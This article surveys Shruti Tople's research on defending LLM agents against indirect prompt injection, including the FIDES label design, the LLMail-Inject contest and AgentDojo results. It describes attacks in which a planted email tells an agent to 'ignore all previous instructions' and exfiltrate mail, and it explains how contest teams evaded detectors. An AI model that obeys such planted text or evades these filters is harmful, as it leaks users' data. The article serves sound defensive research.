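# Shruti Tople's work on prompt injection and securing LLM-integrated agents

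## Prompt injection, Tople's role and the LLMail-Inject contest

Shruti Tople is a principal researcher at Microsoft who works on computer security and privacy. Before working on AI agents, Tople studied how trained models leak private data. Since 2025, Tople has co-written papers on protecting agents from prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider inserts instructions into the text that a language model reads. Tople and colleagues attach labels to data and have ordinary code check them before an agent acts, so that safety does not depend on the model detecting the attack.

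### How an email can hijack an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, step by step, to carry out a user's task. The developer gives the model descriptions of tools, which are functions the program can run, such as reading a mailbox or sending a message. When a step needs a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and its arguments.

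*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the program around the model as a loop. The program sends the model the whole conversation so far. If the model replies with a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with an answer for the user. Tople is one of the paper's nine authors, and the design it presents is called FIDES.

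Their running example is an office worker who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to a manager. In one of the emails, an attacker tells the reader to ignore all previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. The mail-reading tool returns this email with the others, and the program adds them to the conversation. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's instruction as plain text in one long string. If it follows the attacker's instruction, it requests a call to the sending tool, and the program runs the call with the user's permissions.

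This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never talks to the agent and only has to plant text where the agent will read it. Removing the agent's sending tool would stop the theft, but it would also keep the agent from sending the message the user asked for.

Costa and colleagues assume that the user, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the model are all trustworthy. The attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from outside, and can observe the effects of some tool calls, such as sending an email. A web search can also leak information, because the owner of a site may see traces of the query.

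### Probabilistic and deterministic defences

Most defences try to make the model, or a filter around it, better at resisting such text. Developers train models to prefer the user's instructions over instructions found in data, and run classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs. These defences are probabilistic, meaning that they make an attack less likely to succeed but do not rule it out.

A deterministic defence enforces a fixed rule in ordinary code, whatever the model outputs. This is possible because the model can only request a tool call, and the surrounding program decides whether to run it. In the Project X example, the program could refuse to send mail to an external address once the conversation contains text from an untrusted email, however that email is worded. But a fixed rule also blocks some things the user wanted. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*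 (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, including Tople, concede that agents with such defences appear to complete fewer tasks and process more text than agents with probabilistic ones.

Many products also ask the user to approve risky actions. Costa and colleagues object that people who see too many approval requests stop reading them, and that an attacker can persuade a user to approve an action.

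Companies combine these methods. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists prompts that mark outside text as data and a detector for injected instructions, alongside consent steps and hard blocks on known routes for stealing data. In its guidance for organisations, Microsoft advises designers to expect some attacks to succeed and to use both kinds of defence. Microsoft's 2026 article about software prototypes, *Information-flow control*, credits Tople as a contributor. It gives a blunter rule of thumb, that a model's mistake or an attacker's injection can make an agent do anything it can do at a user's request.

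### From leaking models to agents

Tople holds a doctorate from the National University of Singapore. The staff page, Microsoft's *Shruti Tople*, describes work on measuring and reducing how much information machine-learning models leak while keeping the models useful. In the publication list on a computer-science bibliography, dblp's *Shruti Tople*, the early papers, from 2013 on, are largely about computing on data without exposing it, for instance under encryption. From about 2019, many are about what a trained model reveals. One recurring topic is membership inference, where an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data.

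Tople's work moved towards agents in 2023 with *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, written with eight colleagues (Wutschitz, Köpf et al., 2023). The paper starts from the observation that an organisation usually knows who may open each of its documents, but ignores this information when it trains a model on them and relies on generic protections instead. The best known is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no one person's data has much influence on the result. Its settings are hard to interpret, and it assumes that people's data are independent, which fails when ten colleagues all write about the same project.

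The paper's proposal is to keep the list of permitted readers attached to each item, as a label, and to treat privacy as a matter of information-flow control: labels travel with the data and decide where it may go. The goal has an exact form. For a group of users U, let D_U be the part of a dataset D that every member of U may read. A system f that answers a query x satisfies *non-interference* if, for any two datasets D and D′,

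D_U = D′_U implies that f(x, D, U) and f(x, D′, U) have the same probability distribution.

Documents that the group may not open therefore cannot affect what the group sees. The paper's example is a writing assistant for a shared document, where only some of the co-writers know about a secret project. An assistant that satisfies the definition cannot reveal the secret to the others, whatever they ask.

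Wutschitz and colleagues compared four designs on two collections of scientific articles. A public model with no access to the private documents was safe but performed worst. A single model fine-tuned on everything with differential privacy could do better only by allowing some leakage. Separate models, each fine-tuned on what one set of readers may see, gave a strict guarantee against leakage but became unmanageable as the number of users grew. The researchers preferred the fourth design, in which a model looks up permitted documents when a user submits a query. It gave the same guarantee, scaled well, and still worked when permissions changed.

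That preference leads to the agent problem, because text retrieved at query time enters the model's prompt, as the attacker's email does in the Project X example. A document that everyone in the group may read can still contain hostile instructions, and the 2023 paper's definition of non-interference covers only secrecy. The paper does mention that a user might check whether an answer's sources are trustworthy. FIDES adds a trust label that a program can check. Six of the nine people who wrote the 2023 paper, including Tople, also co-wrote the FIDES paper.

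Tople has published attacks as well as defences, but her agent papers are all about defence, and dblp's list up to February 2026 includes no prompt injection attack on agents. Most of her attacks are on privacy, though a 2021 paper covers copying language models through their query interface, and an earlier one covers fooling text classifiers. The earlier paper, *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (Pal and Tople, 2020), found that classifiers built on public language models pick up irrelevant features, such as the length of an article. Shortening real news stories was enough to make one detector label 78% of them fake. Extra training meant to harden the classifiers did not stop the attacks. These were small models with a single narrow job, so the result does not carry over directly to agents, but it is an early case in Tople's work of a defence added through training failing against text written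 to defeat it.

Tople's current work is part of Microsoft's *Project Roma*, whose page lists Tople among the team's eleven members. Microsoft says the team aims to build a protective layer that gives strong guarantees even when the models misbehave.

### The LLMail-Inject contest

Microsoft ran a public contest, LLMail-Inject, that bears directly on how well probabilistic defences hold up against people who know about them and keep trying. Tople is not named as an organiser or as a co-author of the paper on its results, so the contest is background to Tople's work rather than part of it. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* does list four of Tople's co-authors on FIDES as organisers: Andrew Paverd, Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Santiago Zanella-Béguelin.

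*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to attack a simulated email assistant. A contestant wrote one email to an imaginary user, who then asked the assistant for a summary or asked it a question. The contestant won if the assistant responded by sending a particular message to a particular address, although nothing in the user's request called for sending anything. Contestants knew which defence the assistant used. They could not see what the model wrote, but after each try they learned whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether a detector had caught it, and whether the model had called the sending tool with the right arguments.

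The contest had four retrieval levels. In the first two, the attacker's email was always among the two or ten messages that the model read. In the third, the email first had to rank among the ten most relevant to the user's question. In the fourth, the attacker also had to steal a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox by getting the model to include it in the outgoing message. The organisers combined these levels with two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and five defence settings, for a total of 40 sub-levels.

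The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 292 teams. Of their 370,724 submissions, 3,018 (0.8%) succeeded end to end. A second phase, in March and April 2025, used only the first two retrieval levels, improved the detectors and added a blocklist of attacks that had already worked. Of the 90,916 submissions in that phase, 306 (0.3%) succeeded, and none got past all the defences combined on the OpenAI model.

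In the main phase, about 24,000 submissions made the model produce exactly the tool call the attacker wanted, and detectors caught roughly seven in eight of those. Contestants also faced a trade-off, because toning an email down enough to pass a filter tended to weaken its influence on the model. Nearly one in five of the submissions that detectors caught made the model call the sending tool, compared with 4% of those that got through undetected.

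Counting by team gives a less comfortable picture. These are the results for the fourth retrieval level with GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | How it works | Share of teams that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | A classifier looks for injected instructions in the text | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | Markers set the emails apart as data, and the prompt tells the model not to obey anything inside them | 52.9% |
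| TaskTracker | A classifier compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails | 44.0% |
| LLM judge | A language model gets a prompt to look for injections | 31.8% |
| All together | One email must get past every defence | 16.6% |

Each percentage is a share of the teams that tried that sub-level, and Abdelnabi and colleagues counted only the 62 teams that had tried something at every retrieval level. The 16.6% therefore represents at most about ten motivated teams. The fourth level was designed to be the hardest, but teams attacking GPT-4o-mini had their lowest success rate on the first.

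Fewer than one submission in a hundred worked, but a sixth of the teams beat the whole stack and more than half beat Prompt Shield. The first rate counts submissions and the other two count teams, so a team that failed 200 times and then succeeded added 200 failures to the first but counted as a success in the others. If each try had an independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in n tries would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.8%, that is 55% after 100 tries and 98% after 500. The average team made about 1,270 submissions, spread over many sub-levels.

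The formula is only an illustration, because teams learned as they went, so real tries are not independent, and the 0.8% combines easy and hard sub-levels. One team reported that once it had a working pattern, a language model could generate variants of which one in every 10 to 15 got through. Among teams that succeeded, the first success came after an average of 89 submissions against Prompt Shield, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the LLM judge, with a very wide spread around those averages.

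The team figure matters most against a persistent attacker, who needs only one success, loses little from failed attempts, and can send the email that works to many people. The contest made persistence easy, since it set no penalty for failed attempts and told contestants which stage had stopped them. A real mail service could throttle a suspicious sender and would not normally reveal what had stopped an email. But real attackers have an advantage that contestants lacked. The top scorer, quoted in Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, pointed out that an attacker would first practise on their own account, where they could see the model's replies.

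The successful emails also suggest why filters struggle. Some disguised their text or imitated the formatting of a conversation with the model. Others read like ordinary office correspondence, which often contains legitimate requests. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that a classifier looking only at the text cannot tell a request the model will only summarise from one it will act on.

Both models in the contest are now old, and Phi-3 did not support tool calls at the time, so the organisers had to improvise them. Newer models are still vulnerable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, from the security company Gray Swan, reports a 2026 public competition against 13 leading models, with 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. Gray Swan kept repeating the competition, most recently in August,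 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The tasks and rules differ too much from LLMail-Inject's to infer a trend from the two sets of results.

The bigger gap, for judging Tople's work, is that LLMail-Inject included no information-flow defence. Its results give a reason to look beyond better filters, but they don't show whether labels would work. The set-up would also have made a fixed rule look more useful than it is. The simulated user never wanted an email sent, so a program that refused to send any would have stopped every attack in the contest without inconveniencing that user. The office worker in the Project X example does want a message sent, so a useful rule has to let the summary reach the manager while keeping the rest of the mailbox from the attacker.

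## The FIDES design and what its theory guarantees

FIDES labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. A rule needs both pieces of information to let the Project X summary reach the manager while keeping the rest of the mailbox from an attacker. Most of the design's complexity comes from making the label checks permissive enough for an agent to do useful work.

### What the design trusts

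Costa and colleagues assume that the user, the developer's set-up and the model can be trusted, so hostile text can enter only through data that tools fetch. They also assume that the attacker cannot see the model's prompts and replies. The risk varies by tool. A search of a company database returns confidential but trustworthy text, while a web search returns public text that anyone could have written.

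FIDES still depends on a trustworthy model, even though its checks do not rely on the model to notice an attack. When everything in the conversation comes from trusted sources, the integrity check approves any call the model requests. A model with a hidden backdoor could then do harm, and so could one that misreads the user, a risk that Costa and colleagues acknowledge. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and security firms, instead treats the model as an untrusted component.

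### Labels and policies

In the simplest version, each piece of data carries an integrity label, T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and a confidentiality label, L (public) or H (secret). When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the *join* of their labels, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both. So T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H. For example, a summary of ten trusted emails and one untrusted email is untrusted.

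"Secret" is too crude for an office, where different people may read different documents. The confidentiality label can instead be the set of permitted readers, and the join is then the intersection of the sets. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, a text that draws on both has the label

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A may not read the second document and D may not read the first, so neither may read the combined text. Integrity labels can be sets of possible writers, but their join is the union, since any of the four people could have planted something in the combined text.

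Tools attach labels to the data they return, either to a whole result or to single fields, such as the body of an email. The program labels a model's reply with the join of the labels on everything in the prompt, because it cannot determine which parts influenced the reply. It labels a tool's result with the join of the labels on the request, its arguments and any stored data that the tool read.

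All of this depends on the initial labels being correct. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have forwarded it to others. They also mention that a system could relabel a document as "trusted" if an injection detector finds nothing in it. The labels would then depend on a probabilistic defence, and they warn against relying too heavily on such detectors.

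Before each tool call, the program checks two policies:

1. **Consequential actions.** The program runs a call with effects that matter, such as a payment, only if the request and all its arguments are trusted.
2. **Confidentiality.** The program sends data out only if everyone who will receive it is among its permitted readers.

The second policy limits where the data can go, but it does not stop an attacker from hijacking the agent. The first policy alone lets a user share a confidential file with someone new, because a request that arises in a trusted conversation presumably reflects what the user wants. Requiring both gives the strongest protection but also blocks this deliberate sharing.

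### How one email taints the conversation

An agent's planner decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. A basic planner adds every message to one conversation history, the *context*, and keeps a single label for all of it. Joins can only make that label more restrictive.

In the Project X task, the context starts out trusted because it holds only the developer's instructions and the user's request. When the mail-reading tool returns messages from outside, the context becomes untrusted. Every later request inherits that label, so the program will not send the summary, even if all the emails are harmless. The agent cannot take any consequential action for the rest of the conversation.

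### Variables and the quarantined model

FIDES avoids the taint by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), by the programmer Simon Willison, introduced this idea. In his design, a privileged model interacts with the user and requests tool calls but never receives untrusted text, which is processed by a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the text in variables, and the privileged model refers to them by name. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake in the software could expose the privileged model to untrusted text.

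FIDES hides only the parts of a tool result that would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner compares each part's label with the context's label, stores any such part in a new variable, and shows the model only the variable's name. The model might therefore see when an email arrived, if the mail system generates that field, but not the subject or body. When the model later passes a variable to a tool, the planner substitutes the contents, which keep their original label.

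The Project X task then takes three calls. The agent reads the emails into a variable, has the quarantined model summarise it, and sends the result, also a variable, to the manager. Nothing untrusted has reached the planner's model, so its request to send is trusted. The summary is still untrusted, so the program needs a finer policy than the first one above, one that requires the request and the recipient to be trusted but not the message body.

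A hostile email can still corrupt the summary, for instance by telling the quarantined model to leave it blank. A policy that required a trusted message body would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from sending any summary of outside mail.

The check on the recipient fixes a weakness in the original pattern. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who designed the related system CaMeL (2025), pointed out that hiding text from the planner does not protect the values extracted from that text. As Willison recounts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user might ask an assistant to send Bob a document using the address in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, so the document goes to the attacker even though every step of the plan was correct.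 In FIDES, the extracted address would carry the untrusted label of the notes, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the call.

### A meeting request, call by call

The same three calls work for Project X whatever the emails contain. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-independent. In a data-dependent task, the planner has to learn something from the data before it can choose the next call. In their example, a user asks the agent to read the top three emails, check whether any contains a meeting request, and create a calendar event if one does.

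If the planner's model reads the emails to find out, the context becomes tainted. If it never learns what is in them, it cannot decide whether to create an event. FIDES lets it learn very little. The planner can tell the quarantined model what type of answer to give, such as yes/no or one option from a fixed list, and the software that generates the answer rules out anything else. Willison had already allowed an exception to his pattern for answers from a fixed set of categories. FIDES records the type in the label, so that a policy can take it into account. The types are ordered by how much information they can carry:

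yes/no ⊑ fixed list of options ⊑ free text.

The task takes five calls:

1. `read_emails(number=3)` fetches the emails, and the planner hides their contents in a variable.
2. `query_llm` asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request, with a yes/no answer. The answer goes into a second variable.
3. `inspect` reveals that answer to the planner's model. If it is no, the agent stops here.
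4. `query_llm` asks the quarantined model for the details of the event, in the format that the calendar tool expects. These go into a third variable, which the planner's model never sees.
5. `set_event` creates the event from the third variable.

The fifth call fails under a strict policy, which accepts a tool call only if the model based it on trusted sources, because after the third call the context contains a value from untrusted emails. No plan could avoid this, because the user's request makes the agent's action depend on the emails. Costa and colleagues therefore relax the policy to allow `set_event` when the only untrusted data in the context is a yes/no answer, which they argue is unlikely to carry a prompt injection.

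A hostile email can still get the quarantined model to answer yes when nobody has asked for a meeting, or no when a colleague has. It can also determine the event's date, time and participants, since those come from the same emails. But it cannot make the planner's model call another tool, because that model receives only the yes or no.

The amount of information in an answer is also an imperfect measure of the harm it can do. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, but that is enough to cause harm if a yes makes the agent pay an invoice. Costa and colleagues suggest that the quarantined model could also choose from a list of tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email, and an attacker who controls that choice can make the agent forward an email. The join of two yes/no types is still yes/no, so the label doesn't show whether a context contains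 one such answer or ten, although ten answers can select among 1,024 possibilities. A policy could count the answers by looking at the history of calls, which the framework allows. Costa and colleagues left constrained answers out of their benchmark tests, so they support this part of the design only by argument.

### Explicit secrecy

The formal guarantee for confidential data is a property called *explicit secrecy*. It requires that if exactly the actions the agent performed in a run were repeated on a data store with the same public contents but different secrets, someone who can see only the public data would see the same result both times.

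In symbols, write d₁ =_L d₂ when two data stores agree on all their public contents. Let σ be the planner's state and m the latest message, and let g be the function that gives the effect of a run's actions on a data store. The definition treats the model as deterministic. The pair (σ, m) satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every d₁ and every complete or partial run from (σ, m, d₁) with effect g,

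d₁ =_L d₂ implies g(d₁) =_L g(d₂), for all d₂.

Suppose an agent calls a tool that copies a salary file onto a public web page. Different salaries would produce different pages, so the agent violates explicit secrecy. Now suppose the agent looks up a salary and posts "hello" on the page only if the salary is above 100,000. In a run where it posts the greeting, that action has the same effect whatever the salary is, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy, even though anyone who sees the greeting learns that the salary is above 100,000.

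This second kind of leak is an *implicit flow*, in which an observer learns something from the agent's choice of actions. Explicit secrecy does not cover implicit flows or side channels, such as how long the agent takes or the length of the network packets it sends.

Read literally, the formula also misses a more direct leak, because the function g keeps each call's arguments as they were in the original run. If the agent reads a salary into the conversation and then writes it into a public message, the formula treats the salary as a constant and does not count the message as a leak. Here the mechanism is stronger than the definition meant to describe it. The label checks catch the leak because the argument inherits the secret label of the conversation it came from.

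### Why not ask for more?

Non-interference, which Tople and others had required of a question-answering system in 2023, would also rule out the "hello" leak. Costa and colleagues think it is too restrictive for an agent because it would amount to forbidding any call with publicly visible effects after any call that might have read a secret. An agent that had opened a confidential mailbox could not then search the web, even for something unrelated. They point out that explicit secrecy is an established compromise, used in web browsers and in TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones.

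Other researchers have since tried to do better. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, track labels through an agent's decisions as well as its data. Their model writes a complete plan, including any branches and loops, before a single tool runs. A checker then walks through the plan with an extra label, pc, for the decisions that led to the current step. At a branch that depends on a condition p, it computes

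pc′ = pc ⊔ λ(p),

where λ(p) is the label of the data in the condition, and every step in either branch inherits pc′. In the meeting task, the yes/no answer would keep the low integrity of the emails, and so would the step that creates the event. If the calendar tool required trusted input, the checker would reject the plan before the agent had read any mail. SPA makes no allowance for an answer being short.

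On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of agent tasks and attacks, Girrens and Wang found that turning on SPA's stricter label checks cut the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. Successful attacks fell from four in 949 attempts to none. The tracking of branches does not explain the whole drop in completed tasks, because most rejected plans passed untrusted data directly to a sensitive tool, which a FIDES policy could also forbid.

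CaMeL also fixes its plan before seeing any data. Its model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and the interpreter tracks where each variable came from and who may read it. FIDES instead plans one step at a time and can react to an answer it has inspected.

The best evidence that non-interference can be practical comes from Garby, Gordon and Sands's *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). They designed a small programming language for agents and proved, in the proof checker Lean, that every program in it satisfies a form of non-interference, though a program can still leak information through whether it finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent did about as well as CaMeL with its policy checks switched off, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. This is only one group of tasks, but it suggests that Costa and colleagues were too pessimistic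 about what an agent could do under the stronger property.

Garby and colleagues also object to how FIDES makes exceptions. When a policy lets a yes/no answer through because it is small, a reviewer looking at the run cannot tell a harmless answer from a leak. Their programming language requires an explicit command to treat untrusted data as trusted, and a reviewer can look for that command.

### Are the labels too restrictive?

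A model's reply takes the most restrictive labels in its prompt, even if most of the prompt had no influence on it. As an agent gathers material from more sources, more of its replies are labelled "untrusted" and "secret", and the policies block more actions. Security researchers call this *label creep*. Hiding text in variables delays it, but some tasks require one model to read several sources together.

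Before FIDES, Tople and nine co-authors proposed a remedy in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024). It keeps only the labels of the inputs that the answer needed. In one example, a user asks how many people live in New York City, and a search returns a trusted page that gives about 8.4 million and an untrusted page that gives around 8 million. The trusted page is enough to answer, so the answer need not be labeled untrusted.

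Their method first runs the model on the prompt x and all the documents C, which gives an answer y. It then considers a less restrictive label L′ and keeps only C|L′, the documents that L′ allows. A score U measures how readily the model would produce the same answer from a given set of documents. The new label is acceptable if the score falls by no more than a chosen tolerance λ:

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C|L′) ≤ λ.

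The method then discards y, runs the model again on the smaller set of documents, and returns the new answer with the label L′. The second run makes the label safe because the new answer's text cannot depend on a document left out of that run. An attacker may still fool the test into dropping a document that mattered, and the answer may then be worse.

Siddiqui and colleagues tried this on 40 manually written conversations with an agent, using two sizes of the Llama-2 model. A less restrictive label was possible in 20 of them, and the method found it in 17 cases with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. Asking the model which documents it had used worked in 9 cases with the smaller model and 16 with the larger. On a larger set of questions about news articles, the method improved the label in 57% of the cases where improvement was possible with the smaller model, but in 39% with the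 larger.

The method needs extra model runs, and their number can grow exponentially when there are many different labels. An attacker can also add distracting text so that the system never finds a better label, which makes the agent less useful but no less safe. The method cannot help when the user asks about the untrusted text itself, as with the outside emails in the Project X task. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could accommodate the method, but they left it out for simplicity.

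In 2026, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still described how to propagate labels through language models as an open problem. Among other directions, it recommends removing or altering parts of the input and measuring how the model's actions change, which is close to the test that Siddiqui and colleagues use. Their second run gets a safe label by keeping the excluded text from the model. When an answer actually draws on both trusted and untrusted sources, nobody has a reliable way to give it a better label than "untrusted".

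## Benchmark tests of security, task completion and human approval

A policy check that blocks attacks also blocks some of what users ask for, so a fair test of FIDES has to measure both security and task completion. Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works for a simulated user while an attacker plants text in the data it reads. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; a Slack workspace; a bank; and a travel agency. In the bank, one user task is to pay the bill in a certain file, and one injection task is to send as much money as possible to the attacker. Ordinary code then checks the agent's answer and the simulated accounts to decide whether the user or the attacker succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that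 works on the agent might also work on the judge.

Costa and colleagues measured task completion by running the benchmark's 97 user tasks without attacks. They measured security by pairing each user task with every injection task in its setting, using 36 injection tasks in all. They used one attack, Tool Knowledge, throughout, in which the planted text names the tools the agent should call. It belongs to the family of attacks that worked best against GPT-4o, the 2024 OpenAI model behind most of their results. They repeated the completion tests with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from late 2024, and averaged the results over five runs.

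### Why no attack succeeded

The basic planner, which adds everything it reads to one conversation, let 152 injections through. FIDES with its policy checks off let 21 through, because its planner could still reveal hidden text to its model and act on it. Tool Filter, a probabilistic defence that asks a model to pick the necessary tools before the agent starts, let 20 through. With policy checks on, no injection succeeded against any planner, including the basic one.

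These counts include manual corrections. AgentDojo's own code counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks and about 20 against the basic planner with checks. In one Slack task, the benchmark counts an attack as successful when the agent requests a tool call, even if the program refuses to run it. Another attack created a calendar event with no participants, which the policy allows because it leaks nothing. Some attacks only made the agent recommend a particular place to visit, which requires no tool call. Blocked calls clearly should not count, but the recommendations are more debatable, because they could mislead a traveller and FIDES only labels the text as untrusted.

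An outside test, reported in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), had similar results. It used a different program to enforce the FIDES policies, without the variables or the quarantined model, against the same attack on GPT-4o. AgentDojo counted the attack as successful in 69 of 4,745 attacked runs (1.5%), compared with 25.2% for an undefended agent. Of these successes, 23 were Slack attempts that the program had blocked and 46 were hotel recommendations.

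The zero is partly a result of how the experiment was set up. AgentDojo has no security labels, so Costa and colleagues added them, marking as untrusted every type of field that any injection task targets. If one injection task used the body of an email, all email bodies were untrusted. Every attack was therefore correctly labeled. The test shows that the program enforced its policies and that those policies covered these attackers' goals. It doesn't measure how well the model resists injections, or how often a real company would label hostile text as trusted.

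Using a fixed attack matters less here than it would for a filter, because an attacker gains nothing by rewording an email when the rule ignores its wording. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a defence that stops any one attack, and they want researchers to add attacks that adapt to each defence. Tool Filter's figure of 20 could rise under adaptive attacks, as persistent contestants in LLMail-Inject showed for other probabilistic defences.

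An attacker could still look for actions that the rules allow, and the benchmark's rules were looser than the strictest ones in the design. For consequential calls such as payments, the program checked only whether the request arose in a trusted context, not the labels on the arguments. An email could be sent from a trusted context even if its recipients had no permission to read the contents. Under these rules, the attack in which someone edits Bob's address in the meeting notes would pass the check, because the false address never enters the planner's context, which stays trusted. FIDES can express a policy that blocks this attack, but the reported scores come from policies that do not.

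### What the checks cost

The table gives the percentage of user tasks each planner completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack. The last column is the unweighted average of the four settings.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
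| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Policy checks halved the basic planner's completion rate, and FIDES recovered about a fifth of the loss. FIDES completed 50.0% of tasks, compared with 41.9% for the basic planner with checks. Costa and colleagues describe this as completing 8% more tasks, but the difference is 8 percentage points, or about 19% more tasks. With o1, FIDES averaged 60.8%, well above the basic planner's 44.4% with checks but still far below its 84.0% without them.

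The gap has two causes, and the better model reduced only one of them. With GPT-4o, hiding text in variables lowered task completion by 24 points even without the checks, because the model confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. With o1, the drop was only 6 points. Turning on the checks lowered FIDES's task completion by another 11 points with GPT-4o and 17 with o1. Many of these failures are intended. For example, the policy forbids the agent from following the instructions in a file, even when a bank customer asks it to, because the file contains untrusted text. The researchers classify about a fifth of all the tasks as data-dependent, like the meeting request. In banking and Slack, the share is over 40%.

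Travel tasks were the exception to the overall gain. With GPT-4o and checks enabled, FIDES completed 41% of them, compared with 73% for the basic planner. Many travel tasks need only tools that the policy allows in a tainted context, so hiding the text brought no benefit and gave the model more chances to make mistakes. The gap was smaller with o1, where FIDES completed 68% and the basic planner 75%.

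Attacks narrow the gap in task completion between protected and unprotected agents, because injected text also diverts an agent from the user's task. In attacked runs with GPT-4o, the unprotected basic planner's average fell to 72%, while FIDES with checks stayed at 50%.

The agents completed some tasks by luck. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES classified a transaction as suspicious because the amount was large, without reading the untrusted subject line. Its context therefore stayed trusted, which allowed it to change the password. A simpler planner, which could pass variables but not read their contents, found the price of a New Year's gift by picking the only payment made on 1 January.

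The labels also affect how much the policies reduce task completion. Treating every email body as untrusted is stricter than a company would need to be if it could verify which messages came from colleagues. But fields that no injection task targets counted as trusted, although a real attacker might be able to write in some of them. In the outside test of the FIDES policies, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* found that they cut completion from 79.0% to 32.2%. A more detailed policy, which traces where each argument came from instead of judging the whole context, kept completion at 57.3% with a similar rate of successful attacks. But it needed rules for each kind of action, and a gap in those rules let through three hotel bookings that the attacker wanted.

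### Should approvals count as a cost?

In 2026 Kolluri and colleagues, including Tople, argued that these comparisons were unfair to deterministic defences. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* points out that FIDES's 50% is for an agent that never asks a human for help, while the unprotected agent's score assumes it may take any action. In practice, a cautious company would make the unprotected agent ask before every consequential action. The paper's example is GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant that can read files by itself but asks before other kinds of tool call.

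The paper therefore counts approvals. Let τ be the sequence of tool calls in one run, and let v(τ) be the number of those calls that fail the policy check and would need a human's approval. For n tasks with runs τ₁ to τₙ, the two measures are:

- **Approval load** = the sum of v(τᵢ) over the tasks completed correctly.
- **Completion with at most k approvals** = (the number of tasks completed correctly with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n.

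When k is zero, the second measure is the share of tasks that the agent completes with no human help. With no limit on k, it is the ordinary completion rate. For the basic agent without labels, every consequential call counts as needing approval.

Approval load excludes failed tasks. In those tasks, agents mostly kept repeating blocked actions until, in the researchers' view, a human would have given up on them. An agent can therefore have a low approval load because it completes few tasks, so the load has to be read alongside the completion rate.

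The argument succeeds if the company would otherwise insist on approvals, because labels let the program skip the request whenever a call satisfies the policy. If the company would instead accept some risk and let a filtered agent run freely, the relevant comparison is still the earlier one of 84% against 50%. Kolluri and colleagues left probabilistic defences out of their experiments because they give no guarantee, so they didn't test an agent that asks for approval only when a filter raises an alarm. They acknowledge that companies also ask for approval for reasons that labels don't remove, such as mistakes by the model or legal requirements.

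### PRUDENTIA

The planner in FIDES is not given the policies that the program will enforce, so it may reveal a hidden email unnecessarily, taint its context and have every later action blocked. PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, includes each policy in the tool's description and has the model track whether its context is still trusted. Before revealing the contents of a variable, the model has to call a planning tool and state why it needs to see them and which calls it expects to make afterwards.

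The model can also ask the user to endorse a particular piece of untrusted data so that it is treated as trusted. Suppose a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential call. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes tainted and the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the context stays trusted and the agent can make the calls without asking again. The prompt tells the model to ask for endorsement if it expects to make more than one such call after reading the data. Otherwise, it should reveal the data without asking and let the user approve the single call.

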